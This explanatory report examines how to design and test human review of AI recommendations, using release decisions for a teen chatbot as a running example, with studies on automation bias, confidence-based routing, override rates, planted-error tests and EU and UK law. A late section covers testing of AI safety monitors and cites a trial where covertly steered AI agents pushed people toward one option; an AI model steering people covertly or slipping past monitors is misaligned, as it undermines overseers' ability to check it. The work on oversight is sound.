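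The last row is the worst in both columns because it adds persuasive reassurance. It seems sensible for a reviewing model to give arguments for its warnings but not for its reassurances. When it finds nothing wrong, it can list what it searched for and where. An entry such as "searched for 14 phrases about dieting, in English" shows the reviewer some of the search's limits, which a paragraph on the chatbot's supportive tone would tend to hide.

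### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce the influence of a verdict is to delay it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. One version makes them record their own decision first. Jain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses its review software based on what reviewers like would probably reject the most effective design.

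Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Applicants wrote six essays, which evaluators graded from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric. Those with at least 18 points in total could come to an interview day, where different staff assessed them without knowing their grades.

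The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three procedures. In the first, a person graded the essays alone. In the second, a person recorded a grade, then saw GPT-4's grade and could revise their own. In the third, only GPT-4's grade counted. The share of applicants whom the organisation eventually hired was about 11 percentage points, or 73%, higher with GPT-4 grading alone than with human grading alone. Showing evaluators GPT-4's grade after they had recorded their own brought no significant improvement. These evaluators overrode GPT-4's grade in most cases and took slightly longer over each application.

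The comparison makes GPT-4 look better than it was if GPT-4 simply graded more generously. The hiring rates appear to be shares of all applicants, and only people who are interviewed can be hired, so a procedure that invites more people to interview will tend to have a higher hiring rate. Even so, the advice made strikingly little difference to evaluators who could see it.

Part of the reason was that evaluators marked down essays written with a language model, and GPT-4 did not. About 60% of applicants had used one. Evaluators gradually learned to recognise these essays and penalised them, although the rubric did not tell them to. They were about 25% less likely to follow GPT-4's advice on these essays, and they relied on it less as time went on. The experiment had no group that saw GPT-4's grade first, so it cannot show how many of the overrides happened because evaluators had already committed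 to their own grades.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a more general explanation. In its online fact-checking experiment, people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. People who have just written down a verdict seem especially likely to overestimate their own accuracy.

A release panel should therefore ask for a first verdict only from people who have some evidence to base it on. If five members have each read ten pages and write "launch" on Wednesday, the company would learn almost nothing from their verdicts, and the members might then defend them on Thursday. It would be better to give them selected passages from the logs first, ask for a verdict, and only then show the recommendation. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists similarly saw the areas marked as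 suspicious only after they had looked at the images themselves.

The panel also needs a rule for when its members disagree with the model. If they wrote "launch" and the model recommends "withhold", they could be required to open the evidence behind the recommendation before overruling it. If they wrote "withhold" and the model recommends "launch", they should need a specific new fact to change their minds, not just the model's general confidence. This rule makes warnings harder to dismiss than reassurances because a mistaken launch does more harm than a mistaken decision to withhold.

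### When less information works better

People may make better decisions when they see a simple "yes" or "no" than when they see a risk score as a percentage, although many systems show the percentage and it seems more honest. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports this result from an experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors. Participants read simplified versions of real loan applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the borrower repaid on time or denying one that the borrower didn't.

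One group worked without AI, and another saw an AI's score for each applicant as a percentage. Three other groups saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The group with the 50% threshold did best. Its decisions were 6 percentage points more accurate than those of the group without AI, and 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than those of the group that saw the exact score. Unlike cognitive forcing, the simpler signal was popular. Given a choice, more than half of participants preferred either a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full score.

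The method works by grouping cases that people misjudge with cases that they judge correctly. Suppose an applicant's score is 58%. Someone who uses the score properly will approve the loan, but a nervous loan officer may not. If the officer sees only "above 50%", the applicant looks the same as one with a score of 95%, so the officer approves both, which is a better decision than the officer might have made with the exact score.

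In theory, the best threshold is roughly where a rational person who knew only the AI's score would switch from "deny" to "approve". This was 50% in the experiment because both kinds of mistake were equally bad. They aren't equally bad in a release review. If a wrong "safe" is *r* times as bad as a wrong "unsafe", a rational panel should withhold the product whenever the probability of a serious problem exceeds 1 / (1 + *r*). If *r* is 20, that threshold is just under 5%. A signal that showed only whether the risk was below 50% would group a product with a 30% chance of harming children with a safe one.

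A bigger limitation is that the loan specialists' own views of an application did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong. Anything that moved the specialists towards the AI was therefore likely to make them more accurate. On DeepMind's 280 hard sentences, by contrast, people were better than the AI, and pushing them towards its verdict made their judgements worse.

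The two studies are compatible if the right display depends on whether the model or the panel is better at answering the question. Where tests show that the reviewing model is more accurate, as it might be at detecting whether the age check was on, a "yes" or "no" is enough. Where the panel knows more, as with the meaning of a remark about a girl's mother, the model should supply the passage without a verdict. Neither study supports the common practice of showing a verdict with a percentage for confidence. In DeepMind's experiment, the verdict caused no clear over-reliance until a confidence score was added, and Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident.

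### How far to condense the evidence

The panel could read raw logs, selected passages or a summary. Researchers call the move from detail to summary *information abstraction*. *Designing for Oversight* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2026) examines how this abstraction and dependence on AI affect how people supervise decision-making teams.

DeepMind's groups offer a rough comparison of three levels of condensing, and the middle level did best, at least for raters new to the task. Raters who got only the search results took the longest but were right 68.7% of the time on the hard sentences, about the same as without help. Those who also got selected quotes, the middle level, reached 73.3%. Those who got the AI's own account of the evidence, with its verdict, reached 69.8%, which was not significantly better than having no help.

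A program can check a quote against its source, but no comparable check exists for a summary such as "the chatbot was generally supportive". DeepMind's software rejected any output whose quotes did not match the web page word for word, so raters could be sure the quotes were real, though not that the source was reliable or the selection fair. A company could easily run the same check on passages from its own logs.

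But some problems, like the discrimination in the hiring and lending experiment, are seldom visible in individual passages. Gaube and colleagues point out that long-term oversight often works with data aggregated over days or weeks. The panel would learn little about the Spanish conversations from reading the eleven flagged ones, but would see immediately from a count of flags by language that none were in Spanish. The most useful page would therefore combine verbatim passages with simple counts and very little connecting prose.

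### AI critics

A model can look for faults in someone else's work instead of summarizing the evidence. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to help people find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual humans, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more real faults also reports more invented ones.

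A release panel has to weigh the problems a critic finds against the time needed to check its objections. Suppose a cautious critic raises five objections to a launch, four of them sound, and a thorough one raises 20, eight of them sound. If each objection takes 15 minutes to check, the panel needs 75 minutes for the first list and five hours for the second. The thorough critic finds four more real problems, and the panel spends about 56 extra minutes for each. That would be reasonable for a children's product but too long for a new button colour.

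In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps mainly when the AIs have information that the judge lacks. In their own study, debate avoided over-reliance but did not raise accuracy, perhaps because raters ignored it. The two analyses together were twice as long as any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Debate may suit a release panel better, because the models have read the 4,000 pages and the panel has not. Anthropic relied on the same advantage when it used Mythos Preview to criticise a draft system card, because that model could read far more internal discussion than any outside reviewer.

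A critic can also reduce the risk that the quotes selected for a summary leave out the worst ones. If one model chooses the quotes and another searches the logs for evidence against a launch, the second may find a damaging conversation that the first left out. This helps much less if both models misread Spanish in the same way.

### One page of the dossier, line by line

These findings can guide the redesign of a page about the chatbot for teenagers. The left column shows typical lines from the original, and the right column shows possible replacements. In this example, the logs contain 1,330 conversations of about three pages each.

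| Original line | Redesigned line |
|---|---|
| "Recommendation: approve, with monitoring." | "Your own provisional verdict, with one reason: ____. You will receive the model's recommendation on Thursday." |
| "Age check effective in all runs." | "Age check: on in two thirds of runs, off in one third. Testers switched it off (engineer's appendix, linked)." |
| "Eleven conversations flagged for attention." | "The 11 highest-scoring conversations, each with the passage that raised the flag. The list stops at 11 for reasons of space. The twelfth scored almost as high." |
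| "The chatbot handled sensitive topics supportively." | "Strongest evidence against a launch: the chatbot told a 14-year-old that her mother need not know (log linked)." |
| "No conversation encouraged dieting." | "Flags for dieting: none in 1,120 English conversations, none in 210 Spanish ones. Nobody has tested this flag in Spanish or read the Spanish logs." |
| "Overall risk: low (confidence 87%)." | Deleted. |

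The recommendation moves to Thursday so that members commit to a view first, and asking them for a reason should discourage them from writing "launch" without opening anything. The recommendation should also specify what the monitoring will measure and what result would stop the release. Otherwise, "with monitoring" makes approval sound safer without requiring anyone to do anything.

The line on the age check can be short because it reports a matter of record, on which the panel has no special insight. The panel needs to see passages from the flagged conversations because the specialist is better than the model at judging what they mean. A critic supplies the evidence against a launch, with a link that lets members see whether the critic has taken the remark out of context. This evidence replaces a general reassurance that no member could have checked.

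Reviewers no longer see the overall risk score because nobody has shown that the model's confidence is reliable for launches, as DeepMind's researchers did for factual questions. If the company later tests the model on past launches and finds its estimates accurate, it could restore the line, saying whether the risk is "above" or "below" the level at which its policy requires withholding a launch.

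The original line on dieting gives the panel no reason to look further. With the new one, the member who reads Spanish knows to check the Spanish conversations. If she reads 40 of the 210, chosen at random, she has an 86% chance of finding at least one of the nine in which the chatbot explains how to hide skipped meals. Reading 40 takes four hours at two minutes a page.

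## Which cases can be left to the machine?

A specialist could usefully spend four hours on the Spanish conversations, but a company that makes thousands of product changes a year cannot give each one that much time. The usual answer is routing, in which the machine decides the easy cases and reviewers get the uncertain ones. Supporters argue that reviewers add little where the machine is almost always right, and that people can't stay alert while checking hundreds of trivial changes, such as new button colours. If they are right, moving an hour of review from the easy cases to the uncertain ones prevents more harm without adding review time.

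### What a review is worth

Let *m* be the probability that the machine decides a case wrongly, *h* the probability that a reviewer does, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a human review. The company should leave the case to the machine when

(*m* − *h*) × *L* < *c*

Suppose the machine is wrong in 0.2% of cases and reviewers in 0.1%, and a review costs $500. If a wrong decision costs $100,000, the machine's extra errors cost an average of $100 per case, so the company should automate. If a wrong decision costs $1,000,000, the extra errors cost an average of $1,000 per case, and the review is worth paying for. Review becomes worthwhile when a wrong decision costs more than $500,000.

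A company can easily put the wrong numbers into the formula. The machine's error rate has to come from the kind of case it would decide, not from all cases. The reviewers' error rate has to come from real reviewers with a full queue, who may be no better than the machine by the end of the day. The loss has to include harm to users, because a company that counts only its own fines and refunds will automate too much.

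A company should use this calculation to decide what share of cases to automate, rather than start with a target such as the 90% in Meta's internal documents.

The same calculation can also justify more human work. Reading all 4,000 pages of the teenage chatbot's logs would take about 133 hours, or $8,000 at $60 an hour. If that lowered the chance of a wrongful launch by one percentage point, and a wrongful launch did $1,000,000 of harm, the reading would be worth $10,000. In that case, the Friday deadline, rather than the cost, stops the panel from reading everything.

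### People who overrule a confident machine

The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, in its August 2026 version, directly tested whether reviewers add little on easy cases. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each of thousands of statements based on Wikipedia was true. The researchers then *calibrated* the estimates, adjusting them to match the actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true. Online participants saw the estimate, could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

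In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, and so was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI. People were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range.

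The best policy was therefore to let the AI settle every statement outside the range and give people those inside it, along with the AI's estimate. In a second round, 2,000 other people tested this policy against several alternatives.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
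| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people without its estimates elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people with its estimates elsewhere | 74.9% |

The best policy beat assisted people by 2.6 percentage points and the AI alone by 1.6. The gains are small, but the policy also cut the time people spent, averaged over all statements, from about 45 seconds per statement to 20. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements made no significant difference. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work between people and the AI, as it did when Google DeepMind's researchers gave people the sentences on which their AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

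When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they overruled it too often, so over-reliance alone doesn't explain these results. If they had copied its answers in those cases, their review would have added nothing but done no harm, because they would have been right exactly as often as the AI. They also put in less effort when it was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. A manager who saw only the time records might conclude that they were rubber-stamping the AI's answers.

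Participants were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The reduced effort did little to lower accuracy.

Professionals can under-rely on AI for a different reason. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes a related experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, but access to it did not make them more accurate on average. They judged their own readings sensibly but gave the AI's too little weight. They also treated its readings as independent of theirs, although both were based on the same X-ray. When the AI's reading was uncertain, radiologists did worse with it than without it.

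According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, people who perfectly combined an AI's information with their own would always add something, so the AI alone would never be more accurate. But if people double count the information they share with the AI, and the overlap is severe, the AI alone does better whenever it is more capable than they are. A release panel that reads only the reviewing model's summary shares almost all its information with the model. The company should give such a panel evidence beyond the summary, or admit that the model is making the decision.

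As models improve, people help in fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues combined their data on human behaviour with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with web search. They predict that Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time, while people who saw its estimates for every statement would be right 83.0% of the time. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone.

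That prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The whole study also treats a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" as equally bad, which a release review cannot do. The results support routing as a method, but a company would have to find its own cut-offs.

### A tool that passes, fails or asks

MIT Solve, whose competition entries Lane and colleagues used in their experiment, has put routing into practice. Its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimates how likely an application is to get through the first round of screening. The tool labels likely applications "Pass", unlikely ones "Fail" and the rest "To Review". A member of staff decides the cases marked "To Review".

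The programme received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Screening them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved the screening time. Most of the saving probably came from applications that nobody had to screen, since Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* reports that AI assistance did not significantly speed up individual reviews in an earlier test.

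Staff then audited 80 of the tool's automatic decisions and disagreed with ten. The tool had passed eight applications that staff would have failed, and failed two that staff would have passed. When staff looked at those two again, they decided that the tool had been right about one and that the other would not have reached the semifinals anyway. Given the sample size, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%.

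MIT Solve calls wrongly passing an application a safer error than wrongly failing one. This is right for a competition, because people review every passed application again in the next round. A product launch has no next round, so a company that copied this tool would need a much stricter cut-off for "Pass" than for "Fail".

The audit also found that in 53% of the applications that the tool and staff both failed, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. A wrong reason doesn't harm an applicant who would have failed anyway, but it suggests that the tool may rely on patterns that happen to fit this year's applications and might not fit next year's.

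Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of the "To Review" applications, depending on the subject, and only 3% of that group reached the semifinals. MIT Solve is therefore considering letting the tool reject more of them. The harm from a mistake is small, but applicants may object to automatic rejection however accurate it is, and a funder that has to repeat the whole review loses any savings from using the tool. In October 2026 the funder CRANE promised to reassess all applications to a cybersecurity research call after a backlash against non-human review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

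Companies will seldom face such a backlash over automatic approvals. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and can complain, but a girl who uses a wrongly approved chatbot doesn't know that nobody reviewed it. Complaints will therefore push a company to have people review the machine's rejections, even though its approvals can do more harm.

### Confidence about unfamiliar products

Routing cases by an AI's confidence works only if that confidence matches how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o because they had almost 42,000 statements of the same kind with known answers. They note that a designer can recalibrate an AI when the cases change slowly, but a new kind of product is a sudden change. The company's first chatbot with a memory may get the same 99.8% confidence as its last ten chatbots without one, even though the model has had no examples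 of failures caused by memory.

Suppose the machine actually misjudges 3% of such products and reviewers misjudge 1%. If each error costs $100,000, the machine's extra errors cost an average of $2,000 per case, four times the price of a review. But a router that relies on the model's stated confidence would still automate these cases.

The best approach is to send unfamiliar products to human reviewers however confident the model is, and to define "unfamiliar" by facts that someone can look up. The company could list the user groups, languages, types of data and technical abilities it has already reviewed. A product with anything not on the list, or with a new combination such as a memory feature for teenagers, would go to a reviewer until the company had decided enough similar cases to test whether the model's confidence is reliable on them.

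The number of test cases needed depends on how large a loss an error would cause. If a model makes no errors in *n* test cases, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). The table uses this rule to show how many error-free test cases would justify skipping a $500 review. Its figures are cautious because they assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Machine error rate at which a review pays for itself | Test cases needed, with no errors |
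|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| $1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |

A company with 20,000 reviews a year could collect the cases for the third row in three years, but the last row would take 300 years. The formula is therefore useless in practice for the worst harms, because nobody can measure the error rate it requires. Even the upper rows hold only if the company finds out about every error in its test cases.

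When the tool's error rate for a type of harm is unknown, the company should choose which cases people review by how bad the outcome could be, regardless of how likely the model rates it. People would always review features for children, features that use health data and models with dangerous abilities. A weakness of this approach is that nobody knows the reviewers' error rate on these cases either. But reviewers can ask for another test or refuse to decide when the evidence is too weak, which a tool that returns only "Pass" or "Fail" cannot do.

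### Small changes that add up

A router evaluates one change at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the company launches its homework chatbot for teenagers after a full review, then extends the chatbot's memory from a week to a year, makes its tone warmer, adds a bedtime notification and lets it start conversations. Each change looks minor, but together they turn the chatbot into a companion that contacts a 14-year-old at night and remembers what she told it months ago.

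The formula can miss this even when every number in it is right. If leaving a change to the machine adds a 0.02% chance of a $1,000,000 loss, the expected cost is $200, less than the $500 cost of a review. After 30 such changes, the expected cost is $6,000. Reviewing all 30 separately would still cost more than that, at $15,000, but one review of the whole product might catch most of the problems for $2,000.

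So the company should review products as well as changes. A person could look at the whole chatbot after every 20 automated approvals or every six months, whichever comes first. The reviewer should compare it with the last version that a person reviewed, because the difference from last week's version will look trivial every time.

### Teams that learn the wording

Product teams will soon notice which descriptions get instant approval. A team whose "companion memory" went to a full panel may call the next version "saved preferences". As colleagues share the forms that worked, the model's error rate rises, even though neither the model nor the products have changed.

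The fact-checking experiment offers no guidance here, because its participants wanted correct answers as much as the researchers did, apart from the effort involved, and nobody wrote the statements to get past the AI. A product team that wants to launch on Friday may want approval more than a correct assessment, and may write its submission to get past the AI.

One defence is to route cases by evidence that the team didn't write for the review, such as the data the software can access, the age settings and the testers' logs. If the code stores conversations for a year, the routing reflects that, however the team describes it on the form. The company can also record how often a team changed its answers before it got a low-risk result.

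The other defence is *random human review of automated approvals*. Suppose the machine approves 10,000 changes a year and people review 5% of them before launch. Those 500 reviews would cost $250,000. If a team has mislabelled ten changes, there is a 40% chance that a person will review at least one of them. Reviewers should start from the product and its logs, because the team's wording could mislead them as easily as it misled the model.

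Random review is good at detecting a large failure but much worse at confirming that everything is fine. If new wording raised the machine's error rate to 3%, the 500 reviews would include about 15 wrong approvals. At an error rate of 0.2%, they would include about one, and even if the reviewers found none, the year's 10,000 approvals could still include up to 60 wrong ones. The company can improve its chances of finding wrong approvals by also checking more of those that were close to the cut-off, but it should keep part of the sample random so that teams cannot predict which changes a person will review.

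### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Routing easy cases to the machine also changes the reviewers' work. Hard cases take longer, so a manager who expects the harder half to take half the time will overload the staff. Reviewers may also lose their sense of what is normal. Someone who reads only suspicious conversations could start to see secrecy in every mention of a parent, or get so used to alarming material that moderately alarming conversations seem harmless.

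A queue with more real problems in it may also keep reviewers more alert than one full of decisions about button colours, since people searching pictures for tools missed far more of them when tools were rare. It is not known which effect is stronger. In the second round of the fact-checking experiment, each participant judged at most eight statements under any one policy, too few to show what happens after a year of hard cases.

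The random sample can help here as well. If reviewers get 1,500 referred cases a year and the company mixes in, unmarked, the 500 automated approvals it would have paid to review anyway, a quarter of the queue will be cases the machine classified as easy. Reviewers keep seeing ordinary products, and because they don't know which cases the machine approved, they have no verdict to defer to.

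## How can human review be tested, and what does the law require of it?

A company can also test how well a reviewer works by mixing ordinary cases into the reviewer's queue, if somebody knows the right answers. Without those answers, the company has only indirect measures, such as how many cases its reviewers closed or how often they disagreed with the machine.

### The override rate

The *override rate* is the share of a machine's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect, but a low rate can mean either that the machine is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking it. Suppose three companies each process 1,000 recommendations to approve or withhold a launch. Company A's model is wrong ten times, and a careful reviewer rejects exactly those ten. Company B's model is wrong 100 times, and its reviewer reads nothing and rejects ten at random to appear diligent. Company C uses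 the same model as Company B, and its reviewer also reads nothing, but rejects 100 at random because a manager has demanded more disagreement.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 108 | 180 |

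Companies A and B have the same override rate, and Company C has the highest rate but makes the worst decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well as counting rejections.

The override rate is more informative when compared with the machine's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI builds and tests, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes makes mistakes is not reviewing. That is true in the long run, but a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in 50 recommendations. In that case, even a perfect reviewer would override nothing.

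### Better measures

Asking reviewers how carefully they worked is not a very useful way to test their review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes *perceived* oversight (how thorough people think they were), *behavioural* oversight (what they did to check) and *effective* oversight (whether they found and fixed the problem). Its participants wore eye-tracking glasses while doing programming tasks with an AI agent, whose output contained no defect, an obvious one or one with no visible signs.

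In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that judged the interface by a satisfaction survey would probably have considered it a success.

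The most useful measure is reviewers' accuracy, calculated separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. For the invented company whose reviewers corrected 48 of their model's 120 mistakes, accuracy was 92% when the model was right and 40% when it was wrong. A single average would have hidden the second figure. To calculate both, the company needs cases with known answers, which can be past launches or new cases with planted errors.

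Time spent on the evidence is easier to record, because the software can log which files a reviewer opened and for how long. If each claim in a summary takes 15 minutes to check, a panel that spent 50 minutes on the evidence checked at most three claims. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If the time available is too short, the company should stop calling the step human review.

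*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some evidence that opening the source matters. In its experiment, 30% of the drafts under review contained an error. When reviewers were wrongly told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40. Some errors got through, but reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they opened a line that exposed it. The experiment does not cover how people search for rare errors, so a release panel may behave differently. Review time is also easy to fake once it becomes a target, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

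In a *blind re-review*, a second reviewer decides a case from the evidence without seeing the first verdict or the reviewing model's output. Suppose the company re-reviews 200 cases and the second verdict differs in 30 of them, or 15%. Reviewers also disagree without AI, so the company needs to know how often two unaided reviewers differ. If they differ in 10% of cases, only the other five percentage points suggest that the model influenced the first verdict. The direction of the disagreements also matters. If the first reviewer approved and the second refused in 25 of the 30 cases, the model's reassurances are a likely cause. Blind re-review is expensive, but it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant in a test.

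### Planting errors

A company can also put deliberate errors into its risk summaries and count how many the reviewers catch. If it plants 50 in a year and they catch 30, the detection rate is 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If the reviewing model makes 40 serious errors of its own in that year, the reviewers would miss 16 of them at the measured rate, or 10 to 22 across the interval.

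Fifty planted errors are therefore enough to show that review is far from reliable, but too few to show whether it is improving. If the reviewers catch 35 the next year, the improvement could easily be due to chance. The company would have to plant about 350 errors a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%.

The average can also hide the most important weakness. Suppose 25 of the planted errors were false statements, such as "age check effective in all runs", and the other 25 were flags that the company had removed from the list. The reviewers might catch 24 false statements and only six missing flags. They would still average 30 out of 50, despite making 19 omission errors and only one commission error. The company also needs to include summaries without planted errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50.

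Other fields already run tests with known answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of US airport screening, where the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often they notice. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know, or face sanctions.

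Planting errors in a release review would probably take more time than planting false images in airport screening, because a panel may spend hours investigating a false sentence in a summary, while a false image holds up only one bag. Someone outside the panel must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remain before the launch. Reviewers may also resent secret tests, or dismiss a real warning as another test. A company can avoid most of these problems by planting errors in the files of past launches, but then reviewers are more likely to know that they are being tested.

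People behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think planted errors plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch errors in real work. Planting many errors also makes errors less rare, which makes them easier to notice. The extra vigilance is welcome, but the company can't assume it will last once the planting stops.

AI developers have tested their automated monitors more than their human reviewers. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real AI agents' work to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. AI then filters and summarizes these further, and people review about 50 of them. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarizing and human review steps, and OpenAI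 lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and reporting how many of them the decision-makers override. They cite a trial in which each person's AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. This result is more or less worrying depending on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

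A developer that releases a dozen models a year would need more than four years to test 50 planted errors in live decisions at one per release. It could instead hold ten rehearsals with five errors each, but a hurried panel will tend to miss several errors in the same file, so the result would be less certain than 50 separate tests. The rehearsals would also take several days of senior staff time, which seems reasonable for checking the last human step before the release of a dangerous model.

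### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

No law discussed here requires a company to publish a detection rate, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The article applies to *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems for filtering job applications, identifying people biometrically and managing migration, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The provider, the company that develops such a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

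Awareness is a weak requirement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, points out that it would be hard to enforce in court. A regulator can check whether a screen displays a warning, but can hardly check whether an employee has it in mind while working. They also criticise the Act's focus on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan followed faulty advice despite a 20-hour course that taught them to evaluate such output, so a provider could satisfy the awareness rule without preventing many errors.

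The word "effectively" may be more demanding. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) interprets the draft of Article 14 as requiring, at a minimum, that oversight measures be capable of reducing the risks they are meant to reduce. If regulators adopt this reading, a provider may have to show test results as well as a warning label.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Under the new dates given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The original date for the stand-alone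 systems was 2 August 2026.

Even then, Article 14 will not normally cover the invented release panel, because using a model to advise a company on whether to launch a chatbot is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The article matters if the system under review is itself high-risk. For example, a panel reviewing a tool that filters job applications must make sure that recruiters can oversee the tool. The Act also requires the provider to manage the tool's risks, but does not specify how much of the evidence the provider's own reviewers must read.

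### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individual people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An obvious way around this rule is to have an employee sign whatever the machine recommends.

The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with the person. Otherwise, there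 would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank generally cannot explain the score and the agency could say it had made no decision.

The judgment does not apply to a release panel, because launching a chatbot is not a decision about a particular person. But the same reasoning fits. If the panel nearly always does what the reviewing model recommends, the model's two pages are in effect the decision.

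UK law now has an explicit test under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The test is in the section of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended in 2025, which concerns law enforcement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, describes the same test for other organisations in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, human involvement has to be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

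A reviewer who signs without reading, or who reads carefully but cannot refuse, would fail this test. Failing it does not make the decision unlawful. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the 2025 changes replaced a prohibition that had exceptions with "a right of challenge with safeguards". People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. Hogan Lovells (2026) reports that the ICO consulted on its draft until 29 May 2026 and expected to publish the final version that summer.

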